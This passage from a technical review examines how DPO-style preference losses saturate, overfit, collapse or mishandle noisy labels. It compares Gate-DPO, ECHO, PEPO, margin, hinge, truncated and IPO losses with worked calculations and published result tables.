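DPO's gradient has the same coefficient for both answers, so lowering the rejected answer's probability alone can nearly stop learning on the chosen one. If β is 0.1 and the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 30 while the chosen answer's stays the same, the score gap z rises from 0 to 3 and the slope factor σ(−z) drops from 0.5 to 0.047.

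*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the loss can also saturate while the model still favours the wrong answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one. When training has made the two equally likely, the score gap at β = 0.1 is already 5 and the slope factor is 0.0067. The paper describes this as a trap, but the gradient still points in the right direction and never reaches zero, so training becomes very slow but doesn't stop.

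Mouiche and Bahi designed Gate-DPO (May 2026) to counter the first of these problems. Their method multiplies the rejected answer's contribution to the gap by a gate g between 0 and 1:

z = β · (L(c) − g · L(r)), where L(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The gate g is close to 1 while the rejected answer is reasonably likely and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. In one version, g = σ(50 · (p̄ − 0.1)), where p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. A second version replaces p̄ with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and 0.1 with 0.005. As these probabilities approach zero, the first gate falls to 0.007 and the second only to 0.44. Training treats g as a constant, so it cannot lower the loss by changing g.

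In the example above, a gate of 0.1 reduces the score gap from 3 to 0.3 and raises the slope factor from 0.047 to 0.43. This makes the push on the chosen answer nine times as strong, but the push on the rejected answer hardly changes because it is multiplied by the gate as well as the slope factor.

Mouiche and Bahi compared the methods on four language models and two datasets. They had measured how far DPO's gradient coefficient falls on the same models and datasets, and the table shows this fall over the first 4,500 training examples.

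| Model | Dataset | Fall with DPO (%) | Fall with sequence gate (%) | Fall with token gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Anthropic-HH | 43.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen-0.5B | Anthropic-HH | 46.9 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Anthropic-HH | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Anthropic-HH | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | 63.0 | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-0.5B | UltraFeedback | 67.6 | 58.2 | 54.3 |
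| Qwen1.5-7B | UltraFeedback | 21.2 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | UltraFeedback | 5.0 | 6.5 | 14.3 |

Both gates slowed the fall in seven of the eight settings. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where there was little saturation to begin with.

The effect on probabilities was larger. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability that Pythia-410M assigned to chosen answers by 11.9, to rejected answers by 26.4 and to unrelated answers by 27.6. The model's most likely outputs became even more likely. With the gates, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by 1.2 to 1.3, and that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by about 8.7 instead of 14.5. Gate-DPO made chosen answers more likely in all eight settings.

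These results support the gate, but they don't show that saturation was what had harmed the chosen answers. Mouiche and Bahi's own approximation for a small training step gives the change in the chosen answer's log-probability as proportional to

coefficient × (‖∇c‖² − g · ∇c·∇r),

where ∇c and ∇r are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. In DPO g is 1, so the chosen answer loses probability if the overlap term ∇c·∇r is larger than ‖∇c‖². The coefficient affects only the speed, and keeping it high would make the chosen answer fall faster. The gate can reverse the direction because it shrinks the overlap term. This fits the results for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, where the change in the chosen answers' log-probability went from −7.3 to +11.8 even though the gates slowed saturation only slightly. The diagnostic also favours the gate by construction, since the gated runs compute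 it from the reduced gap.

In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, the gated versions of DPO and three related methods won 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. The test used only 30 prompts, so sampling error alone could explain the smaller advantages.

Saturation should at least shift training towards difficult pairs, as in Sasaki and Sato's measurements. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, instead overfitted the easy pairs and learned less and less from the hard ones. Easy pairs tend to contain very dissimilar answers, which Xie and colleagues found to produce larger updates at the same score gap, and this may explain the result.

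### High ranking accuracy and collapsed text

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) describes models that rank answers almost perfectly but can no longer write coherent text. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving decisions. They used a log-sigmoid loss extended to ranked lists and scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. On 600 new lists, the model put the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but almost every text it generated repeated the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models trained this way, 14 collapsed, most of them into repeating a single token.

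The cause is a shift in the vector that the model computes at each position just before it predicts the next token. During training, these vectors all moved in nearly the same direction, regardless of the prompt or whether the answer was chosen or rejected. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift alone lowered the scores of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on the gap therefore has little gradient to oppose the shift.

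The output layer turns the shift into a constant bonus for some tokens. The model predicts one of these tokens when its bonus exceeds the lead that the base model's top choice had over it. Li and colleagues confirmed this by adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, which then collapsed in the same way. Random shifts of the same size did not cause this collapse. Subtracting half of the bonus from a collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate texts from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

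Whether the shift becomes harmful depends on how far the loss keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Li and colleagues calculated the gap per token at which the gradient falls to about 1% of its initial size. It is 5/β when scores are averaged over tokens. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens, so 5/β is the total gap, and the gap per token is 5/β divided by the answer's length. The table compares Llama-2-7B models trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens, requires a margin and has no reference model. The win rate is against the base model, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge.

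| Loss | Stopping gap per token (nats) | Training budget | Degenerate texts (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1× | 99 | 25 |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 42 | 1× | 99 | 26 |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 1× | 0.7 | 7 |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 3× | 28 | 6 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1× | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3× | 1 | 66 |

Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's early saturation is the better explanation for why it did not collapse. With the normal amount of training, SimPO produced few repetitive texts but often produced strings of unrelated words, which explains its low win rate. It did much better when training began from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Its win rate against that model was 63%, but fell to 34% after three times as much training.

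Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out answers more accurately tended to write worse text, as judged by two reward models. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge and −0.79 with ArmoRM. No people rated the texts. The runs used different losses, and several collapsed, so the correlation doesn't imply that greater accuracy is harmful within ordinary DPO training.

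To prevent the collapse, Li and colleagues penalise the shared shift b directly:

penalty = λ₁ · ‖b‖ + λ₂ · κ · log Σ exp((Wb)_v / κ).

The first term limits the length of the shift. In the second, W is the output layer, (Wb)_v is the bonus for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. When κ is small, this term is close to the largest bonus of any token. The penalty can contain either term or both. The method also subtracts the shift when computing the loss on rejected answers, so that the model cannot lower those answers' scores by directing the shift at one token.

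With these measures, none of four base models collapsed at training budgets where they otherwise would have, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 94% and 96%. The benefit for the generated text is less clear. On the driving data, 2% of Llama-2's texts were degenerate when only an ordinary language-modelling loss on the best answer was added, compared with 6% to 12% when the penalty was added as well. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 64% without the penalty and 65% with it.

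### Is thin coverage the real cause?

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, attribute overoptimisation to thin coverage of the possible answers. They measure how well a dataset covers a policy π with the coefficient

C = the sum over all answers a of π(a)² / π_data(a), averaged over prompts,

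where π_data(a) is the probability that the process behind the dataset produces answer a. If a policy always gives one answer, and that answer makes up 1% of the data, C is 100. If the answer can never occur in the data, C is infinite. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C of any possible policy, including policies that nobody would want. A more cautious method can have a guarantee that depends only on the C of the good policy it is competing with.

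A method called PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-like model on each. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability any model assigns to each answer, corrects for differences in scale, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the three-armed bandit, the single comparison with option 3 falls in only one part. If option 3 won by chance, the model trained on that part gives it a high probability, but nothing in the other parts raises its probability, so taking the minimum removes most of the error.

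The theorem behind PEPO applies to a finite table of prompts and answers, and its bound grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. The theorem also uses a modified loss that caps the score gaps and shifts the sigmoid so that an answer with n wins in N comparisons counts as having won n out of N + 2. Ten wins out of ten then give a gap of log(10/2) = 1.6 instead of infinity. The proof therefore relies on finite gaps as well as on caution about rare answers.

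In practice, Barla and colleagues treat the shift as an adjustable setting and report that it made little difference. They trained several language models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rates rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The PEPO ensembles had three models for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. For a table with 1,000 prompts, two answers each and a 5% failure probability, the theorem would require 40 models.

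At their best epochs, PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, and χPO reached 70.7% and 82.8%. The guarantees for χPO assume that the reference model generated the answers in the dataset, which is not true of UltraFeedback. PEPO was stable even though it keeps a saturating loss, which suggests that a loss without a finite minimum need not ruin a model if the method discounts what only one part of the data supports. But each model in the ensemble trains on only a half or a third of the pairs and so takes fewer steps per epoch, and some of the stability may be due to this shorter training.

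Coverage cannot be the whole explanation either, because the loss still influences how far a model's behaviour moves when the data leave most of that behaviour undetermined. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 runs used the same pairs and base model, so their coverage was identical, but the win rate was 68% with DPO and 25% with per-token ranking.

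## Does requiring a margin prevent overfitting?

A required margin is a minimum score gap that a pair must reach before the loss stops pushing its scores apart. The idea comes from support vector machines, classifiers from the 1990s that leave as much room as possible between two classes. Stopping at the margin would remove one cause of overfitting by preventing scores from growing without limit, but most preference losses that developers call margin losses do not stop there. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" for a loss that has no minimum gap and only multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10.

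### Which margin losses stop?

The shifted log-sigmoid loss is

−log σ(z − m),

which is the plain loss moved to the right by the required margin m. At a gap of 3, the plain loss is 0.049 and its slope has size 0.047. With a required margin of 3, the loss at the same gap is 0.693 and the slope has size 0.5, as if the two answers had equal scores under the plain loss. The shift delays saturation, but the loss still falls at every gap and has no finite minimum.

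The hinge loss, max(0, m − z), does stop: its slope is constant up to a gap of m and zero beyond. So does the truncated log-sigmoid loss,

max(0, −log σ(z) − δ),

which is zero once the plain loss falls below a threshold δ. Setting log(1 + exp(−z)) equal to δ gives the stopping gap, z = −log(e^δ − 1), or 2.25 for δ = 0.1. The scaled loss, −m · log σ(z), uses m only as a weight.

The table compares their push on the gap, and the gap at which the average loss is lowest when a pair has many labels.

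| Loss | Push at z = −1 | Push at z = 1 | Push at z = 3 | Best gap if 80% of labels agree | Best gap if all labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Shifted, m = 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 4.10 | infinite |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 2.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Hinge, m = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 or more |
| Truncated, δ = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.25 or more |

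The shifted loss makes a model overconfident even where the plain loss would not. The margin applies to whichever answer is labelled as preferred, so when 80% of the labels agree, the average loss is −0.8 · log σ(z − 3) − 0.2 · log σ(−z − 3). This is lowest at a gap of z = 4.10, where the model predicts a probability of 0.98 for a preference that is really 0.8. The hinge loss keeps the gap finite, but its best gap is 3 whether 51% or 99% of the labels agree, so the gap no longer measures the strength of the preference. The truncated loss does best here because it keeps the correct gap for true preferences up to about 90% and caps the gap for stronger ones.

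The shift also makes the gap grow faster on a pair with a single label. Repeating the earlier calculation of how fast the gap grows gives

z + e^(z − m) = t + e^(−m),

so for large t the gap is close to m + log t. At t = 1,000 it is 9.9 with a required margin of 3, compared with 6.9 for the plain loss. If the true preference is 0.8, the model becomes worse than an uninformed one at about t = 4.6 instead of t = 29. Under the scaled loss, the gap approaches log m + log t, so a multiplier of 3 adds only 1.1.

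Both losses redistribute training among pairs. A multiplier of 3 triples the push on a pair at every gap. A required margin of 3 multiplies the push on a confidently ranked pair by up to e³, or about 20, but hardly changes the push on a badly misranked pair, which is already close to its maximum of 1. In the linear model of Soudry and colleagues, this redistribution should eventually stop affecting the ranking, because the gaps grow without limit while the margins stay fixed. The weights should therefore settle on the same direction as with the plain loss.

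### Strength ratings as margins

The best-known use of margins is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models. Annotators rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the rejected one. Meta turned these ratings into required margins for the shifted loss and tried a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The helpfulness reward model's average accuracy was 62.5% without margins, 63.0% with the small ones and 62.9% with the large ones. On pairs where the chosen answer was rated significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. On pairs with a negligible difference, it rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with the small margins but fell to 54.3% with the large ones.

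The margins also pushed the scores towards two separate extremes, as expected from the shifted loss, and larger margins did so more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. Meta trained its reward models for the usual single epoch.

Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin's benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. A change in the kind of data may have contributed to this decline. As the models improved during the Llama 2 project, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal, and a margin of zero has no effect on a pair's loss.

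*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain, shifted and scaled losses on the same data. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from slightly better (1) to much better (3). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs that remained after filtering, starting either from the original model or from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

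| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Original model | Shifted | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Original model | Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | Shifted | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
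| Helpfulness model | Scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points. Only the scaled loss improved on the helpfulness model, which scored 93.0 before any training on pairs. In DPO, the three versions performed almost the same. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% (plain), 41.1% (shifted) and 41.0% (scaled), with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

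These results cannot show whether a margin prevents overfitting, because Wang and colleagues stopped training before overfitting could do much harm. Training for more than one epoch drastically raised the validation loss, so they trained for only one, or about 53 steps. For each loss function, they reported the highest RewardBench score among up to four checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues explain the scaled loss's advantage by comparing loss values. When the model correctly ranks a pair rated 3 with a gap of 1, the shifted loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction, but it cannot do so directly, because the shifted loss always falls as the gap widens. The slopes of the losses, which determine how strongly each pair pushes the model, explain the advantage better. If the model misranks a pair rated 3 by a gap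 of 3, the push is 1.0 with the shifted loss and 2.9 with the scaled loss. If it ranks the pair correctly by the same gap, the push is 0.5 with the shifted loss and 0.14 with the scaled loss. The shifted loss therefore directs a much larger share of the training at pairs that need no correction.

Xie and colleagues found less benefit from either loss in the two smaller models they trained on Unified-Feedback, although they tuned the learning rate for each loss. The table again shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

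| Base model | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Plain | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Gemma 2B | Shifted | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| Gemma 2B | Scaled | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plain | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 | 75.24 |
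| Llama 3.2 3B | Shifted | 97.77 | 47.59 | 81.28 | 69.97 | 74.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scaled | 96.65 | 45.83 | 84.05 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Label smoothing | 95.53 | 49.78 | 79.73 | 72.52 | 74.39 |

The shifted loss lowered the average score by about one point with both models. The scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points with Gemma and lowered it by 0.4 with Llama. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to noisy margin annotations, and that neither loss corrects the weak updates on pairs with similar representations. They also suggest that label smoothing weakens the updates on all pairs, including those whose updates were already too small. Adding NormBT, their reweighting by representation distance, raised Gemma's average with all three alternatives. The largest gain was with label smoothing, from 69.95 to 73.46. This supports the explanation based on distance, but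 they did not measure the noise in the margins. Unified-Feedback also combines several datasets, so the same margin may not mean the same thing in each.

The shifted loss raised accuracy on ordinary chat pairs and lowered it on Chat-Hard and reasoning pairs, where the answers are harder to tell apart. This happened in both of Xie and colleagues' comparisons and in Wang and colleagues' comparison from the original model, but not when Wang and colleagues started from the helpfulness model. Llama 2's large margins also helped on clearly different answers and hurt on nearly equal ones. A large margin keeps training focused on obvious pairs after the model has learned to rank them, which leaves less weight for subtle ones.

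### Training past the peak

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) contains a more direct test, because its reward models trained long enough to overfit. The researchers estimated the strength of each preference from the score gaps that several reward models gave it, and used the estimate as the required margin. (As printed, their formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

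With the margin, performance on the original validation set rose until about step 4,500 and then declined, as it did without the margin. The researchers conclude that both models were overfitting to noisy labels. On validation pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, both models' performance fluctuated considerably. Training was stable only when the researchers also corrected or softened the labels that the other reward models' rankings contradicted.

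The difference carried over to reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, language models trained against the plain and margin-only reward models moved rapidly away from the reference model late in training, and their KL divergence from it fluctuated strongly. When the reward models were trained on corrected or softened labels, the divergence grew steadily.

The researchers also trained reward models on only the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. The training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose. Adding a margin alone helped only slightly, which they attribute to the already large differences between the answers in these pairs. Soft labels helped more, and combining the two worked best. This makes mathematical sense because soft labels give the loss a finite minimum and the margin only moves that minimum. Margins improved accuracy, so the researchers still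 recommend them for nearly all preference data, but in these runs the margin did not prevent the later decline.

### Margins in direct preference training

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the same margin for every pair. Its score gap is β times the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and it recommends a β of 2 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5. As the margin increased, accuracy on held-out pairs also increased, but the win rate of the model's answers first rose and then fell.

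SimPO's loss keeps pushing a pair's average log-probabilities apart after the model ranks the pair correctly, even once they differ by m/β, where *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) says the push ends. With β = 2 and m = 1, m/β is 0.5 nats per token, and the sigmoid factor of the slope is still 0.5 at that point. It falls to 0.01 only when the difference reaches 2.8 nats per token.

With Mistral-7B as the base model, SimPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. This is weak evidence about the effect of margins, because SimPO also removes the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens.

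In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a margin alone by adding one to ordinary DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, whose answers have quality scores from language models, and on a random subset of 5,000 pairs. The table compares a constant margin of 1, a margin equal to the difference in quality scores, and the scaled loss with that difference as its weight. Win rates are against plain DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected, and all values are percentages.

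| Training data | Loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Plain | 71.15 | – | 11.7 |
| Full dataset | Shifted by 1 | 71.18 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Full dataset | Shifted by score difference | 71.85 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Full dataset | Scaled by score difference | 72.05 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| 5,000 pairs | Plain | 62.84 | – | 7.7 |
| 5,000 pairs | Shifted by 1 | 61.48 | 53.1 | 8.4 |
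| 5,000 pairs | Shifted by score difference | 61.33 | 56.9 | 10.4 |
| 5,000 pairs | Scaled by score difference | 64.02 | 50.7 | 8.1 |

With few labels, both shifted losses lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.4 points, while the scaled loss raised it by 1.2. The order was reversed for the generated answers, which improved most with margins based on quality scores. If margins worked by preventing overfitting, they should have improved held-out accuracy most on the small dataset, but they lowered it there. More likely, the text improved because the quality scores contain information about how strong each preference is, which the bare labels lack. UltraRM, too, was trained on UltraFeedback, but an independent reward model gave the same order of methods on the full dataset.

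Chittepu and colleagues also tried to obtain margins without numerical ratings. An annotator compares two preference pairs and decides which preference is stronger, and the weaker pair's current score gap becomes the required margin for the stronger pair. These margins had no upper limit because score gaps have none, so the loss fluctuated and could explode. They therefore capped the margins and computed them from a slowly updated copy of the model.

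The choice of comparisons affected both accuracy and win rate. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on held-out pairs reached 80.0%, but the win rate against plain DPO was only 57.8%. With random comparisons, accuracy was 71.1% and the win rate 62.4%. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the first version overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. This was not overfitting in the usual sense, because accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly nine points higher than with random comparisons. The margins do not explain that gain, because accuracy rose slightly further when the researchers replaced the strength judgements with random ones.

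### Hinge and truncated losses in practice

In a small bandit problem with deterministic preferences, Tang and colleagues found that the hinge loss kept the policy closer to its reference model than the log-sigmoid loss did. In their larger experiments, including one on summarisation, the two losses performed about equally well after the researchers tuned β for each. This agrees with the finding of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues that the hinge loss did not prevent overoptimisation.

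In DPO, a hinge loss with a required margin m has zero gradient once the log-ratio gap reaches m/β, so whether this happens during training depends on β. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, the log-ratios rarely reached the margin, even late in training. With β at 1 or above, most gradients vanished after a few iterations and learning stalled.

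They tested hinge versions of DPO and of APO-zero, which uses separate loss terms to raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected answer's. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 34.4 | 15.0 |
| DPO with hinge | 34.6 | 16.4 |
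| APO-zero | 34.0 | 15.7 |
| APO-zero with hinge | 36.0 | 17.1 |
| APO-zero with smoothed hinge | 34.1 | 12.7 |
| Truncated log-sigmoid | 31.1 | 13.9 |

Yao and colleagues argue that the hinge improves the results by dropping easy pairs early, especially those where the longer answer won, which leaves more of the training for hard pairs. This conflicts with their observation that most pairs never reached the margin. Below the margin, a hinge is a straight line that gives every pair the same weight, so any benefit at β = 0.1 must come mainly from that even weighting. The benefit is doubtful because the win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points and, after length correction, DPO with a hinge did no better than the untrained model.

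The truncated loss ranked last. Yao and colleagues blame gradient starvation: the loss removes easy pairs before a small model has learned basic syntax, facts and style from them. They add that the loss treats all pairs beyond the threshold as equally settled, so the model cannot refine the differences between them. They propose fixing this with a smooth cut-off or a threshold that starts at zero and rises during the first one or two epochs.

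Early starvation is possible only under certain settings. At the start of DPO training every pair has a loss of 0.693, so a threshold δ below that removes a pair only after training has widened its log-ratio gap. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a pair drops out at a gap of 22.5, far beyond what the model usually reached in the hinge runs. With δ = 0.5, it drops out at 4.3, which the model could well reach early. The loss also softened the labels slightly, and the researchers tuned their new methods very little, so the poor result is weak evidence against truncation in general.

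### Wrong labels and wrong strength ratings

Limiting the gaps does not protect a model from wrong labels. Suppose annotators rate 500 preferences as slight (1) and 500 as strong (3), and choose the worse answer in 20% of the slight cases and 2% of the strong ones. The table shows how much of the total slope comes from these 110 wrong labels at the start of training and after the model has learned to rank the answers in every pair by true quality with a gap of 3.

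| Loss | Share at a gap of 0 | Share at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sigmoid | 11% | 71% |
| Shifted by the rating | 10% | 27% |
| Scaled by the rating | 6.5% | 58% |
| Hinge, m = 3 | 11% | 100% |
| Truncated, δ = 0.1 | 11% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be robust to label errors because annotators mislabel slight preferences more often, and the loss gives those preferences less weight. The calculation supports this, though the advantage shrinks as the gaps grow. The shifted loss does better at a gap of 3 because the correctly labelled pairs have not yet saturated, but at a gap of 6 the wrong labels supply 81% of its gradient. Under the hinge and truncated losses, the wrong labels eventually supply the entire gradient. These two losses still limit the damage, because they stop pushing on a wrong label once the gap reaches 3 or 2.25 in the wrong direction.

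Mistakes in the strength ratings don't affect losses with a constant margin or a truncation threshold, because these don't use the ratings. If an annotator rates a slight preference as strong, the shifted loss eventually adds 2 to the score gap of a pair with a single label, while the scaled loss adds 1.1. A hinge loss with individual margins also sets a target that is wrong by the full error.

Such mistakes are common. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement between the raw ratings was 0.489 as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Keeping only the three most similar ratings per pair and discarding unclear pairs raised it to 0.878. Part of that increase is automatic, because selecting similar ratings removes disagreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

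## Does a squared loss with a finite target work better?

The hinge loss stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches a fixed size, but never narrows a gap that has grown past that size. A squared loss does both, because its minimum is at one particular gap. The best-known example is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in the same paper that showed unanimous labels cancel the reference model's influence in DPO. Like DPO, IPO trains the language model directly on the log-ratio gap Δ.

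### From preference probabilities to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, ΨPO, which uses preference probabilities instead of scores. Let p(y beats y′) be the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. The model π should maximise

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in RLHF. (Kruzhilov's tolerance has the same symbol but is unrelated.)

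RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ equal s(y) − s(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves s(y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. The log-odds have no upper limit. They are 0 at q = 0.5, 4.6 at 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1, and an infinite reward outweighs the KL penalty at any τ.

IPO uses the identity function instead, Ψ(q) = q. The reward for an answer is then its win rate g(y) against answers from μ. Since no win rate exceeds 1, the KL penalty always counts. By the same argument as for DPO, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ), so for any two answers

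Δ(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′)) / τ.

Win rates differ by at most 1, so the best gap is never larger than 1/τ.

Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, but the dataset contains labels, not win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the label I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if y′ won, can replace g(y) − g(y′). Once the squares are expanded, the two losses differ only in constants and in whether Δ is multiplied by g(y) − g(y′) or by I. Δ equals L(y) − L(y′), where L(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If y and y′ are drawn independently from μ, both products have the same average as (2g(y) − 1) · L(y), so the same π minimises both losses.

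Each preference pair supplies two terms, one in each order. With the chosen answer first, the label is 1 and the gap is Δ. With the rejected answer first, the label is 0 and the gap is −Δ. Their average is

½(Δ − 1/τ)² + ½Δ² = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2τ))².

At τ = 0.1, the target log-ratio gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. The target is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 50 at τ = 0.01. The published loss is also multiplied by τ, which rescales the gradient without changing the target. Up to a constant factor, the loss is (z − 1)² with z = 2τΔ.

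The loss has a single best policy if the dataset can contain every answer that the reference model can produce. Otherwise, infinitely many policies minimize it, as Azar and colleagues show. Like DPO, IPO therefore does not control the probability of answers that nobody compared.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives an explicit formula for the best IPO policy in terms of the preferences, the reference model and how answers are sampled. Sampling matters because an answer's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and always prefer both to C. At τ = 0.1, the best policy's gap between A and B is 1 if the data contain only those two answers. If 80% of the sampled answers are C, the gap falls to 0.2, because C contributes equally to both win rates. Under a Bradley–Terry model that fits the preferences, the gap would not depend on how often C appears.

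### What the square costs

The table shows the best log-ratio gap for two answers with many labels, at β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO. For IPO, the best gap is (2q − 1)/(2τ), where q is the share of labels that favour the better answer.

| Share of labels that agree | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

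If the true preference is 80% and the pair has only one label, IPO trains the model toward a gap of 5 instead of 3. This error is modest if the label is right. The drawback is that IPO hardly distinguishes a 95% preference from a certain one.

The squared loss also penalises pairs whose gap exceeds the target. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair with a gap of 10 has the same loss as a pair with a gap of 0, from which the model has learned nothing. The targets can conflict even when the ranking is perfectly consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each pair has a target of 5, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the neighbouring pairs have gaps of 3.3 and A and C have a gap of 6.7, so the loss pushes down the gap of the pair with the clearest difference.

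The gradient of the squared loss grows with the distance from the target, so a few outliers, such as badly misranked pairs, can dominate an update. At τ = 0.1, the slope in Δ has size 10 at Δ = 0, 30 at Δ = −10 and 110 at Δ = −50. The slope of the DPO loss never exceeds β in size.

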